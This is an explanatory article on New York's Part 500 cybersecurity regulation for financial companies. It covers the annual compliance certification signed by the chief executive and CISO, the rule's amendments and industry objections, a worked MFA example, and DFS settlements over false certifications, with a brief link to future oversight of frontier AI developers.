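# New York's Cybersecurity Regulation for Financial Companies and Its Annual Executive Certification

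## What is New York's cybersecurity regulation, and who must follow it?

New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed by the state. The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) wrote the regulation and enforces it. Each company must run a security program that includes certain controls. By 15 April each year, the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO), who is responsible for the program, must also tell DFS in a signed statement whether the company materially complied during the previous calendar year.

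The annual certification is relevant outside finance because DFS will also begin overseeing frontier AI developers on 1 January 2027, under New York's RAISE Act. The act defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has over $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies most need to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, from theft, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. DFS has collected signed security statements from financial companies since 2018, so people can examine that record before proposing the same duty for AI developers.

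### DFS and the companies it licenses

New York created DFS in October 2011 by merging its banking and insurance departments. Its superintendent writes regulations under the state's Banking Law, Insurance Law and Financial Services Law. Part 500 applies to "covered entities", meaning any person operating, or required to operate, under a licence, charter, registration or similar authorisation under one of those laws. "Person" includes individuals, so self-employed insurance brokers are covered, as are New York branches of foreign banks, mortgage lenders, money transmitters and check cashers. A business that operates without a required licence is still covered, and having another regulator does not exempt a covered entity.

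DFS oversees over 1,900 insurance companies and more than 1,300 banks and lenders, according to a trade-press profile, Insurance Business' *New York State Department of Financial Services*. The sum is at best a rough minimum for the number of covered entities, because individual agents, brokers and loan originators hold their own licences.

DFS supervises these companies largely through examinations. In January 2018, then-Superintendent Maria Vullo announced that all examinations would now cover cybersecurity, with questions on it in the "first day letters" that open an examination, according to Insurance Journal's *Filing Deadline Approaching for New York's Cybersecurity Regulation* (2018). A company must also give the superintendent any documentation about its security program on request.

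The power to impose penalties comes from the three statutes, but Part 500 itself defines a violation. The current definition dates from 2023, when DFS adopted the *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*. A single prohibited act or unmet obligation is a violation, and so is a material failure to comply with any section for any 24-hour period. When setting a penalty, the superintendent must weigh fifteen listed factors and a catch-all. The factors include the company's good faith, its earlier violations, the harm to consumers and, importantly for anyone signing a certification, whether the company provided false or misleading information.

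### How the rule came about

DFS released its first draft of the regulation in September 2016. According to the introduction to the final rule, New York Department of Financial Services (2017), DFS acted because cyber attacks were increasing steadily and estimates of the risk to the financial industry were "stark". It wanted minimum standards for every company it regulated, including those that had yet to adopt a cybersecurity program. The introduction also makes senior management responsible for the program and for filing the annual certification.

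The draft drew more than 150 comments. DFS's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR* records that while some commenters wanted looser requirements, others wanted stricter ones, such as a time limit for identifying a breach or more testing. In December 2016, the department published a revised draft that tied the requirements more closely to each company's assessment of its risks. The revised draft drew more than 60 further comments.

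DFS rejected two of the larger requests in that second round of comments, according to its *Summary of New 23 NYCRR 500*. Several commenters thought New York should wait for federal rules or let companies follow an existing industry standard instead. DFS replied that its rule was consistent with other standards and that the state's financial sector needed a regulatory minimum. Other commenters wanted to drop the annual certification. DFS kept it, calling it "essential to good corporate governance", but offered no evidence for this.

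The rule took effect in stages, starting on 1 March 2017. Companies had until 28 August of that year to put a basic program in place, and until 1 March 2019 to write security policies for their outside vendors. The first certifications were due on 15 February 2018, so the first signers certified compliance before all of the rule's requirements had taken effect.

By the end of that year, DFS had received about 1,000 notices of cybersecurity events. In *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation*, a memorandum to the chief executives of regulated companies, Vullo (2018) wrote that a significant number of the breaches began when an employee typed a password in response to a plausible email. She recommended multi-factor authentication (MFA), a login that needs two kinds of proof, such as a password and a hardware token. She also wrote that reportable events had declined as more businesses adopted MFA, but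 she gave no figures, and the decline may have had other causes.

The regulation's first amendment, in 2020, only moved the filing deadline from 15 February to 15 April, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Deadline Approaching* (2025).

The second amendment changed the regulation much more than the first. By then DFS had examined the security programs of hundreds of companies and investigated hundreds of incidents, and had concluded that the overwhelming majority of incidents involved criminals using the same well-known techniques. DFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation*, a set of training slides, says organisations can protect themselves from more than 90 per cent of the threats they face daily. The slides don't explain how the figure was derived, but it reflects DFS's reasoning that if most attacks are ordinary, the ordinary defences should be compulsory. DFS adopted the amendment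 on 1 November 2023, after three drafts and more than 1,200 comments.

Its requirements then took effect over two years. New reporting and filing rules applied from December 2023, and yearly risk assessments and penetration tests from April 2024. Rules on board oversight, encryption and disaster recovery followed in November 2024, and tighter access limits in May 2025. The last two requirements, MFA for everyone and a complete asset inventory, took effect on 1 November 2025. The April 2026 filing was therefore the first to cover all the amendments, as the law firm Cooley notes in its *NYDFS Refresher Series*, but it covered only two months of those last two requirements. The April 2027 filing will be the first to cover a whole calendar year under the complete rule.

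DFS says the rules modelled on Part 500 include the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners' model law, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors' model law for nonbank firms, including lenders.

### What the program has to contain

A company's program must protect its information systems and the *nonpublic information* stored on them. Nonpublic information covers health information and customer data such as a name together with a Social Security number or an account password. It also covers business information if tampering with it or disclosing it would materially harm the company.

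A company starts with a risk assessment. It identifies what could go wrong with its systems, estimates how serious each risk is, considers its existing and planned controls, and designs its cybersecurity program around the result. It must review the assessment at least once a year, and again whenever a change in business or technology materially changes its risk. A company can easily perform this duty on paper only. In September 2026, DFS issued guidance listing the weaknesses its examiners and investigators repeatedly find. According to Mondaq's *New York State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* (2026), these include undocumented risk decisions and assessments with no demonstrable effect on policies, controls or spending.

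The September guidance gives frontier AI models as an example of a development that may require a fresh risk assessment. It was the seventh cybersecurity letter DFS had sent the industry since January, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance On Risk Assessments* (2026). In May, the department had written to CISOs specifically about frontier models that can speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities and the writing of exploit code, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). Both letters concern what a bank or insurer should do now that such models exist, not how AI developers secure their own systems.

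In addition to the assessment, a company must have a CISO and written policies, which a senior officer or the board must approve every year. The company may hire its CISO from an outside provider, but it stays responsible for compliance. The CISO must report to the board in writing at least annually, and the report must cover plans for fixing material inadequacies. The board must understand enough about cybersecurity to exercise oversight, with the help of advisers if it chooses, and must confirm that management has put sufficient resources into the program.

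Companies may give employees access only to the sensitive data they need for their jobs. They must review everyone's access at least once a year and remove it promptly when someone leaves. They must also limit the number of privileged accounts, which can change security settings or create other accounts, and allow their use only for tasks that require them.

The rule's requirements for multi-factor authentication (MFA) have become much stricter. The 2017 version required companies to use MFA for people accessing internal networks from outside. Companies must now use it for anyone accessing any of their information systems, unless the CISO approves an equally secure substitute in writing and reviews it every year. The amendment also removed text messages to a mobile phone from the rule's examples of a second factor.

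Companies must encrypt nonpublic information in storage and when it travels over external networks. If encrypting stored data is infeasible, the chief information security officer can approve another protection, but the 2023 amendment removed that option for data in transit. At least once a year, a qualified tester must try to break into the company's systems from both outside and inside the network. Between those tests, the company must run automated scans for known weaknesses. It must then make "timely" fixes, starting with the most dangerous weaknesses.

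The asset inventory lists the company's information systems and records details such as each system's owner, location, sensitivity and the date the manufacturer's support ends. Without this list, a company can hardly show that MFA protects every system. The company must also train staff, monitor users' activity and set minimum security practices for vendors that handle its data.

Finally, companies must plan for the day the defences fail. They need written plans for responding to an incident and for keeping the business running, and each year they must test those plans and check that they can actually restore critical data from backups. When an incident does occur, the company has 72 hours to notify DFS. The clock starts when the company determines that a reportable incident has happened, which may be long after the break-in. Reportable incidents are those that:

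- oblige the company to notify some other government or supervisory body,
- have a reasonable likelihood of materially harming a material part of its normal operations, or
- put ransomware into a material part of its systems.

A company may also have to report an incident at an affiliate or vendor. If it pays an extortionist, it must tell DFS within 24 hours and explain in writing within 30 days why the payment was necessary and what alternatives it considered.

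Some of these duties are nearly yes-or-no, such as using MFA (or an approved substitute) for every login. Others, such as "timely" repair or "sufficient" resources, leave a good deal to judgement. The executives who sign the certification in April have to answer for both kinds.

### Large, ordinary and small companies

How much of the regulation applies to a company depends on its size. The largest covered entities are called Class A companies. A Class A company has at least $20 million in gross annual revenue in each of the last two fiscal years, counting all of its own revenue plus its affiliates' revenue from business in New York. It also has either more than 2,000 employees on average over those two years or more than $1 billion in gross revenue in each of them. The 2,000-employee and $1 billion thresholds are worldwide and include affiliates, but only those that share systems, security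 resources or a security program with the company.

Class A companies must have independent audits of their security programs. The auditors can be the company's own staff, provided that they are free to make decisions without influence from its owners, managers or other employees. The regulation sets no fixed interval between audits, and each company designs its audits based on its own risk assessment.

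A company gets a limited exemption if it meets any one of three tests: fewer than 20 employees and independent contractors, less than $7.5 million in gross annual revenue in each of the last three fiscal years, or less than $15 million in year-end assets. Affiliates count towards these limits, though only their New York business counts towards revenue. A firm with 15 people, no affiliates and $50 million in revenue therefore qualifies on headcount alone. The 2023 amendment raised the limits from 10 people, $5 million and $10 million, so more companies now qualify. It also narrowed the exemption. Small companies previously didn't have to meet the multi-factor authentication requirement at all, but now must meet a reduced version of it.

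DFS calls all the others standard companies, and says most covered entities are in this middle group. The main duties for each group are as follows.

| Duty | Class A | Standard | Small, with limited exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and written policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISO and board oversight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Access limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MFA | All users, all systems | All users, all systems | Remote access and most privileged accounts |
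| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penetration tests and scans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Asset inventory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly staff training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident and recovery plans | Yes | Yes | No |
| 72-hour notice to DFS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audits | Yes | No | No |
| Central logging and tools to detect intruders on individual devices | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly signed filing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

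A few groups are fully exempt from the regulation. An insurance agent whose employer is a covered entity, for example, needs no separate program to the extent that the employer's program covers the agent, and certain inactive brokers are also exempt. But being small does not by itself exempt a company from the April filing. *NY Cyber Reg*, a notice from the insurance agents' association Big I New York, tells each agency to log into the DFS portal by the deadline and submit either a certification of material compliance or an acknowledgment of noncompliance.

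## What do the two executives sign each April?

The executives sign either a *certification of material compliance* or, if the company failed to materially comply during the previous calendar year, an *acknowledgment of noncompliance*. A company can't certify only part of the regulation, so if it materially failed to comply with even one section that applies to it, it must file the acknowledgment.

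### The two forms and the records behind them

Section 500.17(b) covers both forms. Under the text that the New York Department of Financial Services adopted in 2023, a company must base a certification on data and documentation "sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" that it materially complied. The evidence can include reports, schedules and certifications from employees or outside vendors. The chief executive of a large bank can therefore rely on others to check logins, but the bank must be able to show the results of those checks.

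A company that certifies does not have to send any of that evidence with the form, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, a web page that answers companies' questions about the rule. DFS receives a signed statement in April and has to ask for the records if it wants to test that statement.

In the acknowledgment, the company must identify every section it did not materially comply with and describe the nature and extent of the failure. It must also give a timeline for fixing the problem or confirm that it has already fixed it.

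Both forms need both executives' signatures. If a company has no CISO, the senior officer responsible for the cybersecurity program signs instead. DFS accepts the signature of a part-time or "virtual" CISO hired from outside only if that person actually oversees and implements the program and enforces its policy. DFS says most contracts with outside CISOs are narrower than that, and in those cases the responsible senior officer can sign.

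Whichever form it files, the company must keep the supporting records for five years and produce them when DFS asks. Even if the company certifies compliance, the records must identify any systems or processes that needed material improvement, along with the repairs made and planned.

A company with several licences files separately for each one, and an affiliate can't file on its behalf. DFS uses the filings, together with examination reports and incident notices, to assess each company's cyber risk.

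### How the wording changed

The 2017 version required only one signature. Before the first deadline, the law firm Patterson Belknap advised companies that either the chair, on behalf of the board, or a senior officer could sign. "Senior officer" included people responsible for operations, compliance or risk, so a head of compliance could certify without the signature of the chief executive or the CISO.

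The standard, however, was stricter. A company could certify only if it had complied with every part of the regulation that applied to it, according to *Cybersecurity*, a guide by the law firm Lewis Brisbois to who could sign. A company with a gap still open at the deadline had no form for reporting it, so it could only certify falsely or not file.

The 2017 text was also unclear about dates. The statement covered "the prior calendar year" but certified that the company "is in compliance". A company that broke the rule in March and fixed the problem by December could cite the present tense to argue that it was entitled to sign.

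The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) printed the old form, the *Certification of Compliance*, as Appendix A to the regulation. In it, the board or senior officer stated that they had reviewed the necessary documents and certified the program "to the best of" their knowledge. That phrase gave some protection to an honest signer who had missed something.

DFS's November 2022 draft removed the words but kept the strict standard. The text proposed by the New York State Department of Financial Services (2022) would have required both the chief executive and the CISO to certify that the company "complied", based on evidence demonstrating "full compliance". A company that "did not fully comply" would have had to file an acknowledgment listing every section it had not fully complied with and every area, system and process that needed material improvement.

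In June 2023 DFS published a revised draft that used "materially complied" in the certification but kept "did not fully comply" in the acknowledgment, so a company with one trivial lapse would have qualified for both forms. The final rule removed the overlap by using "materially" in both.

| | 2017 rule | November 2022 draft | Final rule, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company certifies that it | "is in compliance" | "complied" | "materially complied" |
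| If it can't certify | No other form | It acknowledges that it did not fully comply | It acknowledges that it did not materially comply |
| Who signs | Board or a senior officer | Highest-ranking executive and CISO | Highest-ranking executive and CISO |
| "To the best of" the signer's knowledge | Yes, in Appendix A | Appendix A repealed | Appendix A repealed |
| Failure to comply for 24 hours | Not mentioned | Always a violation | A violation if material |

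The word "materially" made the certification easier to sign honestly, but dropping the knowledge qualifier made signing riskier because a sincere signer can now certify something false. DFS sets the wording of the current forms on its website, but section 500.17(b) does not limit the statement to what the signers know.

### What the industry objected to

The trade associations for Wall Street firms and large banks worried most about brief lapses. In their letter on the November 2022 draft, SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute (2023) gave two examples. In one, a software patch leaves some employees' MFA misconfigured for a while, but nobody misuses the accounts. In the other, a server is briefly left out of vulnerability scanning after a system change. Under the draft, either lapse would have been a violation once it lasted 24 hours and could have stopped the company from certifying for the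 whole year.

The associations asked DFS to strike the 24-hour clause or limit it to material failures, and DFS did the latter. They also wanted companies to file an acknowledgment only for gaps still open at the time of filing. DFS didn't adopt that proposal, which would have let a company run without a required control from January to December, install it the following March, and file no acknowledgment for it that April.

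The associations also objected to who had to sign. They thought it impractical for a CISO to certify other people's work. The draft covered asset inventories, data retention and recovery from disasters of every kind, and in many companies the CISO runs none of these. DFS partly accommodated them by limiting the recovery plans to cybersecurity-related disruptions, but it kept the rules on inventories and data retention. The associations also wrote that chief executives are often "a few degrees removed" from the security program, and that requiring their signature would produce a "paper-pushing exercise" in which the CISO certifies to the chief executive and the chief executive certifies to DFS.

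The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the largest of the general business lobbies to object, also opposed the second signature. Its letter quotes DFS's reply, from the assessment of comments published that June, that both should sign and be involved because the CISO is in charge of the program and the chief executive of the business. DFS offered no evidence for this reasoning, and the associations had only their members' opinion against it.

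DFS had a precedent in the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a public company to certify its financial statements, as the lawyer Matthew Levine points out in *Reading the Fine Print*. He adds that DFS's own rule on monitoring transactions for money laundering and sanctions is looser, because it accepts a certification from either the board or a senior officer.

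The Chamber's main demand was a *safe harbor*, a guarantee that a company won't be punished or sued if it meets certain conditions. Other commenters had asked for narrower versions. Some wanted protection for violations that nobody had discovered when the company certified, and others wanted DFS to take no enforcement action over anything a company had disclosed in an acknowledgment and was fixing on schedule.

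DFS refused them all, replying that an acknowledgment might describe very serious flaws that put the company and others at risk. It also feared that many companies would file acknowledgments as a precaution against enforcement.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that DFS had dodged the question, since the Chamber wanted protection only for companies that comply. It proposed two levels of protection. A company that certified its own compliance would get a legal defence against DFS penalties and some lawsuits after a breach, while one that obtained an independent audit would get full indemnification.

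The Chamber is right that DFS's reply about acknowledgments doesn't address compliant companies. But DFS wrote elsewhere in the same assessment that a company that meets the requirements faces no penalty under Part 500. So the new protection in the Chamber's plan would have been against private lawsuits. The self-certification level also has an obvious weakness, since a company could gain a legal benefit by judging itself compliant.

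The Chamber also asked DFS to accept outside security standards, such as the framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as satisfying the certification requirement. The final rule only requires DFS to consider, when it sets a penalty, how far the company's policies are consistent with a nationally recognised framework such as NIST's.

Both letters also raised concerns about who would see the evidence. A supplier told the Chamber that its contracts bar clients from disclosing its security practices, and that the rule might force them to give DFS the details. DFS replied that companies need vendors' documentation only "to the extent necessary" to support the certification, and that the amendment doesn't require them to submit it. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute were more worried about DFS's own security, which they urged it to strengthen. A collection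 of acknowledgments would describe the unrepaired weaknesses of New York's financial companies, and the associations warned that attackers who obtained it could use it as a roadmap. This objection seems to merit more attention than it got, because an acknowledgment is useful to a regulator only if it is specific, and the specific details are what an attacker would want.

### What counts as material

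Which form a company files depends on the meaning of "material", which Part 500 doesn't define. DFS explained its approach in the Resource Center in early 2024, shortly before the first filings under the new wording. A company must decide whether its noncompliance was significant given its overall circumstances. It should consider its industry and size, the data it holds or can access, and the nature, duration, scope and potential impact of the failure.

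DFS considers failing to do a risk assessment material, because the rest of the program depends on it. It also considers it material to have no procedures for securing the systems and data that vendors can reach. A single inadvertent lapse that was short and did little or no harm is probably not material. But several immaterial lapses can add up to a material one, so a company can't dismiss them one at a time. It must also keep a record of its reasons for each decision.

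The examples give little help with cases in between, such as a company that did a poor risk assessment or had vendor procedures that half its departments ignored. DFS said in its assessment of comments that "nowhere does Part 500 require perfect compliance". Levine calls this perhaps the most helpful line in the assessment and hopes DFS will heed it.

Section 500.20 treats a material failure to comply over any 24 hours as a violation, but the April form covers a whole year. If a bank accidentally turns off MFA for all its staff for two days, the failure is surely material for those two days, but the regulation doesn't settle whether the bank materially complied during the year. Among the factors DFS lists, duration favors the bank and potential impact weighs against it. A cautious signer would probably acknowledge noncompliance.

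Failing to meet a single obligation is a violation, even if the failure isn't material. The clause about material failures over a 24-hour period is only an example. On a plain reading, a company can therefore truthfully certify material compliance and still have committed violations for which DFS could penalise it.

### A worked example: the missing MFA

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 user accounts. In October 2026 its security staff discover that 60 of them (3%) had no MFA from January until June, when a software update happened to switch it on. The staff then correct the faulty setting that had left it off. Which form may the insurer file for its next deadline, 15 April 2027?

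The company first has to establish whether the accounts needed MFA. In 2026 they did, because the stricter MFA rule was in force by then. If the CISO approved a substitute before January, there may have been no lapse. An approval written in October wouldn't show that anyone had considered the matter at the time.

If the same thing had happened in 2025, the older rule would have applied from January to June. It required MFA only for people reaching the internal network from outside, and DFS counted cloud-based email and document storage as part of that network. Accounts that worked only from a computer in the office could have lacked MFA without breaking the rule.

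The 3% figure is little help in judging whether the lapse was material. If the 60 accounts belonged to trainees using a practice system that held no customer data and couldn't be reached from outside the building, and the complete login records showed nothing odd, the insurer would have a reasonable case for certifying. The case would still be imperfect, because the lapse lasted about 180 days and DFS's example of an immaterial lapse is a short one.

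If ten of the 60 were administrators' privileged accounts, and the administrators could log in from home, a thief with one stolen password could have taken over much of the network at any time in those six months. The potential impact is large even if no one broke in, so the insurer should file an acknowledgment. The same is very likely true if the 60 accounts belonged to claims handlers with access to customers' medical files.

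The repair doesn't change the answer in either case, because the form covers the calendar year and the accounts lacked MFA for half of it. Under the proposal from SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute, the insurer would have had nothing to acknowledge, since it had closed the gap before April. Under the adopted rule, the repair only allows the insurer to confirm on the acknowledgment that it has fixed the problem, instead of giving a timeline.

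Whichever form it chooses, the insurer needs much the same records:

- a list of the 60 accounts, what each could reach, and the dates on which each lacked MFA
- login records for January to June, and the results of any search for misuse
- any written approval of a substitute control
- proof of the repair, and of a check that no other accounts had the same fault
- a dated explanation of why the insurer judged the lapse material or immaterial, taking its other lapses that year into account.

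The staff should also ask why nobody noticed for so long. If the accounts were on a system missing from the asset inventory, the insurer may also have failed to comply with the section that requires the inventory. An acknowledgment must name every section with which the company did not materially comply, so one that names only the MFA section could be incomplete.

If the insurer certifies, DFS won't learn about the 60 accounts in April and may never ask about them. But if an examiner requests the records in 2029 and disagrees about materiality, the insurer will have to answer for an inaccurate certification as well as the missing MFA. DFS has penalised companies for that combination, and the signers face some risk themselves.

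If the insurer acknowledges noncompliance, it avoids making a false statement but gets no immunity. DFS can still penalise it for the missing MFA, and will consider the filing when it assesses the insurer's risk. DFS must weigh good faith and cooperation when setting a penalty, so the insurer can hope for some credit, but the amount is not guaranteed.

DFS worried that a safe harbor would make companies too ready to acknowledge noncompliance. Without one, a company in a borderline case has a reason to certify compliance instead. If it thinks an examination is unlikely, it may well certify, risking a perhaps larger problem later to avoid the attention that an acknowledgment would certainly bring now. The rule relies on the two signers to be more cautious than that.

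Suppose instead that the staff find the administrators' accounts in May 2027, a month after both executives certified in good faith. The certification was wrong when they signed it. On the old form, they could have replied that it was true to the best of their knowledge. That qualifier is gone, and DFS can now ask whether their data was "sufficient to accurately determine" compliance. The discovery suggests that it wasn't. DFS specifically declined to protect companies against violations they had not yet discovered, and section 500.17(b) has no procedure for correcting a certification after filing it.

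### What the certification leaves out

The signers certify that the company had certain controls, not that those controls would stop a particular attacker. According to the passages Levine quotes, DFS describes the standards in Part 500 as minimum practices that every covered company should adopt regardless of its risk assessment. A company can meet them all and still lose its data to a skilled intruder or a dishonest employee.

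In its May 2026 letter to CISOs about frontier AI models, DFS recommends measures that go beyond what the regulation requires. A company that adopts none of them can still truthfully certify compliance if its own risk assessment doesn't call for them.

The certification covers only the previous calendar year, which ends three and a half months before the deadline, so a company whose defences failed in February can still sign an accurate certification in April. The associations' proposal would have required full compliance on the day of signing, and in this respect it was stricter than the version DFS adopted.

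The U.S. Chamber of Commerce thinks prescriptive rules like these create a false sense of security, because executives who have met the requirements believe they have done enough and customers believe their data is safe. DFS doesn't let companies treat the certification as proof of security. A covered company that hires another as a vendor must assess the vendor's security itself rather than rely solely on the vendor's certification.

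## What has the regulator done about false certifications?

In at least five cybersecurity settlements since 2021, DFS has found that a company certified compliance for a year in which it had not complied. The penalties ranged from $1.8 million to $5 million. DFS showed that the company lacked something Part 500 required and concluded from this that the certification was false. It did not have to show that the signer knew the statement was wrong.

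All five cases ended in a *consent order*, a settlement in which a company accepts a penalty and other terms from a regulator without a trial. The table lists eleven orders that dealt mainly with cybersecurity. The fifth column gives the calendar years that the certifications covered, and each certification was signed early in the following year.

| Company | Order | Penalty | Main failures | Certifications faulted | How the case began |
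|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services | March 2021 | $1.5 million | Unreported email breach, weak risk assessment | None | Examination |
| National Securities | April 2021 | $3 million | Missing MFA, two unreported incidents | 2018 | Company reported breaches |
| First Unum and Paul Revere | May 2021 | $1.8 million | Missing MFA | 2018 | Companies reported breaches |
| Carnival | June 2022 | $5 million | Missing MFA, late notice, poor training | 2018–2020 | Series of breaches |
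| EyeMed | October 2022 | $4.5 million | Inadequate risk assessment, shared mailbox login, old data kept | 2018–2021 | Phishing breach |
| First American | November 2023 | $1 million | Uncorrected flaw that exposed customer records | Charged for 2017–2019, no finding reported | Journalist's article |
| Healthplex | August 2025 | $2 million | Missing MFA, no policy for deleting data, late notice | 2018–2021 | Company reported a breach late |
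| Delta Dental (two companies) | April 2026 | $2.25 million | Weak data disposal and incident plans, late notice | None reported | Company reported a breach late |
| Order Express | August 2026 | $250,000 | Generic risk assessment, thin patching policy | None | Company reported ransomware |
| Rocket Mortgage | November 2026 | $2 million | Late notices, missing MFA, no data disposal policy | None reported | Examination |
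| Mr. Cooper | November 2026 | $4.75 million | MFA failures, no full risk assessment for almost four years | None reported | Company reported a breach |

Commentary on other Part 500 orders has focused on the security failures themselves. In 2023 the consumer lender OneMain paid $4.25 million. FindKnowDo's *NY Mortgage Company Settles NYDFS Charges for Cybersecurity Violations* lists insufficient disaster planning, manual reviews of staff access that invited human error, and no formal method for developing software. Pepper and Gambino (2024), in *NYDFS settles with insurance companies over failures in their cybersecurity programs*, describe a settlement with two large insurers over data on more than 120,000 New Yorkers. PayPal paid $2 million in January 2025 after it exposed customers' Social Security numbers on tax forms. Later that year eight auto insurers, whose online quoting tools had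 exposed driver's licence numbers, paid a combined $19 million. *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*, a law firm's article on the auto cases, takes that total as evidence that DFS penalises accumulated violations, not only single failures.

### The charges against First American

DFS opened its first enforcement action under Part 500 in July 2020, against the title insurer First American. A flaw in the company's systems let members of the public see other people's Social Security numbers, driver's licence numbers, and tax and banking details. The company had discovered the flaw as early as 2018, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with title insurance company for $1 million* (2023). A journalist wrote about it in May 2019.

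In March 2021 DFS added seven charges against First American, which the law firm Akin Gump sets out in *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Millions of Dollars in Penalties* (2021). DFS alleged that a backlog of unrepaired weaknesses had grown for years and that the CISO's reports to the board left out how bad it was. The manager in charge of repairs had testified that he had "no technical skills relating to cybersecurity", and First American promoted him to vice president a month later.

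Three of the new charges were for falsely certifying compliance, one each for 2017, 2018 and 2019. DFS alleged that First American knew of material deficiencies each time it certified, which comes close to accusing the company of lying. DFS set a hearing for August 2021 but eventually settled for $1 million, so it never had to prove the allegation. Fava, Falcon and Hasler call the fine relatively small in *Cyber(in)security*. They describe a company that had written security policies but failed to carry them out, while Orrick describes a failure to correct the flaw. The settlement seems to have left out the certification charges.

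### Which order came first?

The law firm Alston & Bird lists a false certification for 2018 among the failures that DFS penalised in its April 2021 National Securities order. DFS may have made its first such finding six weeks earlier, when it settled with Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage lender based in Maine.

An employee there had typed her password in response to a phishing email. The company used MFA, so the intruder also needed her to approve the login on her phone, which she did four times in one day. When a fifth request arrived the next day, she told the company, which blocked the intruder's IP address and took no further action. Nobody worked out which customers' data her mailbox had held, although she handled Social Security and bank account numbers.

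DFS learned of this about 18 months later, during a routine examination that began in March 2020. Regulation Tomorrow notes that the company filed its certification for 2019 during the examination. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* also reports that DFS described the certification in the order. But Akin Gump's summary of DFS's conclusions lists only the failure to notify and the lack of a comprehensive risk assessment, with no separate violation for the certification. National Securities therefore appears to be the first company that DFS penalised for a false certification. The omission is odd, because DFS already had everything it needed in March to make the finding it made against National Securities in April.

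### National Securities

National Securities, a brokerage and insurance firm in New York, certified on 23 January 2019 that it had complied with the regulation throughout 2018. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS settles cybersecurity regulation matter for $3 million* (2021) gives the fullest account of the settlement that followed.

In October 2019 the company reported that an intruder had got into an employee's email account, probably through phishing. The break-in was discovered when someone posing as the employee wrote to the human resources department about changing the account that received their pay. In May 2020 the company reported that an intruder had used the email of a broker at an affiliate. The broker had noticed a suspicious $200,000 transfer from a client's account, and the affiliate found two more of the same size. The affiliate refunded the customers and lost $400,000.

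During its investigation, DFS learned of two older incidents that National Securities had not reported to it. In April 2018, the chief financial officer clicked on a phishing email, and the intruder then set the officer's account to forward messages outside the company. In March 2019, someone broke into an employee's account on the document management system. National Securities told the affected customers both times. It also told several state attorneys general, including New York's, about the first incident, and the FBI and the Securities and Exchange Commission about the second.

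The company also lacked MFA for some email users until August 2020, and its CISO hadn't approved a substitute in writing. It used more than 60 outside applications containing personal information, some of which still lacked MFA when the company signed the order.

DFS found that the missing MFA and the failure to report made the certification for 2018 false, and counted the false certification as a separate violation. Debevoise's *Effective Access Controls, Timely Breach Notification and Other Takeaways* (2021) concludes that DFS treats a certification as a claim of full compliance. Oddly, DFS faulted only the certification for 2018, even though the MFA gap lasted through 2019 and most of 2020.

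The law firm BCLP objected to the MFA finding itself, arguing in *NYDFS Imposes Heavy Fine and Adopts Expansive View of Multi-Factor Authentication Requirements* (2021) that DFS's interpretation was not evident from the plain text of the rule. A reasonable reader of the 2017 rule might have thought that email on Microsoft's servers was not part of the company's internal network and so didn't need MFA. If BCLP is right, an executive could have checked every login, taken legal advice, signed honestly and still have filed a false certification. The 2023 amendment settled this question, but a company can still misread other parts of the regulation, such as the duty to make "timely" repairs.

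### First Unum

The First Unum order came a month later and is simpler. First Unum and Paul Revere, two related life insurers, had reported two phishing incidents. The attackers had taken over several employees' email accounts, according to Linklaters' *NYDFS to covered entities*.

DFS found that the insurers had neither MFA nor an equally secure substitute. Paul, Weiss (2021) report that DFS found the certification for 2018 false for that reason. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS settles cybersecurity regulation matter for $1.8 million* (2021) likewise lists violations of two requirements. So the missing control led to both violations, for which the insurers paid $1.8 million.

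This makes First Unum a good test of how strict the rule was. If missing MFA is enough to make a certification false, a company that decided MFA was too expensive is in the same position as one whose technicians thought they had switched it on. Accidental gaps are not rare. Healthplex lacked MFA on its web email after it moved to a new system. At Rocket Mortgage, intruders got into three email accounts without any MFA check because of a software migration.

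In such a case, an executive who asks in good faith whether the company has MFA could easily be told yes, and that might even be true for nearly every account. Before December 2023, this was no defence, because the rule required the company to certify compliance with every requirement.

### Healthplex

Healthplex, which manages dental insurance plans and holds DFS licences as an insurance agent and adjuster, settled with DFS in August 2025. After moving its email to Microsoft Office 365 in 2021, it did not require MFA for web logins. An intruder then entered a mailbox that held more than 100,000 emails, with sensitive personal and health information on tens of thousands of people, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. Healthplex had no policy for deleting emails it no longer needed, which is presumably why the mailbox held so many.

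The company had 72 hours to report the breach to DFS. Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* notes that the company discovered the breach in November 2021 and reported it in April 2022.

DFS found that the certifications for calendar years 2018 through 2021 were improper. The National Law Review and Pillsbury's *NYDFS Penalty Cybersecurity Regs* both give those years, but Paul Hastings gives 2018 to 2022, perhaps because it counts some certifications by the year of filing.

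The four certifications were probably wrong for different reasons. The missing MFA followed the 2021 migration, so it can't explain why the certifications for 2018, 2019 and 2020 were improper. Those may well have been improper because the company had no policy for deleting data, which an executive could easily have overlooked in 2019.

The certification for 2021 is harder to excuse. Healthplex filed it on time, between January and April 2022. By then it had known of the breach since November 2021 and had long since missed the deadline for reporting it. DFS had a promising case for arguing that the company knew its certification was wrong, but it made the same finding for all four years.

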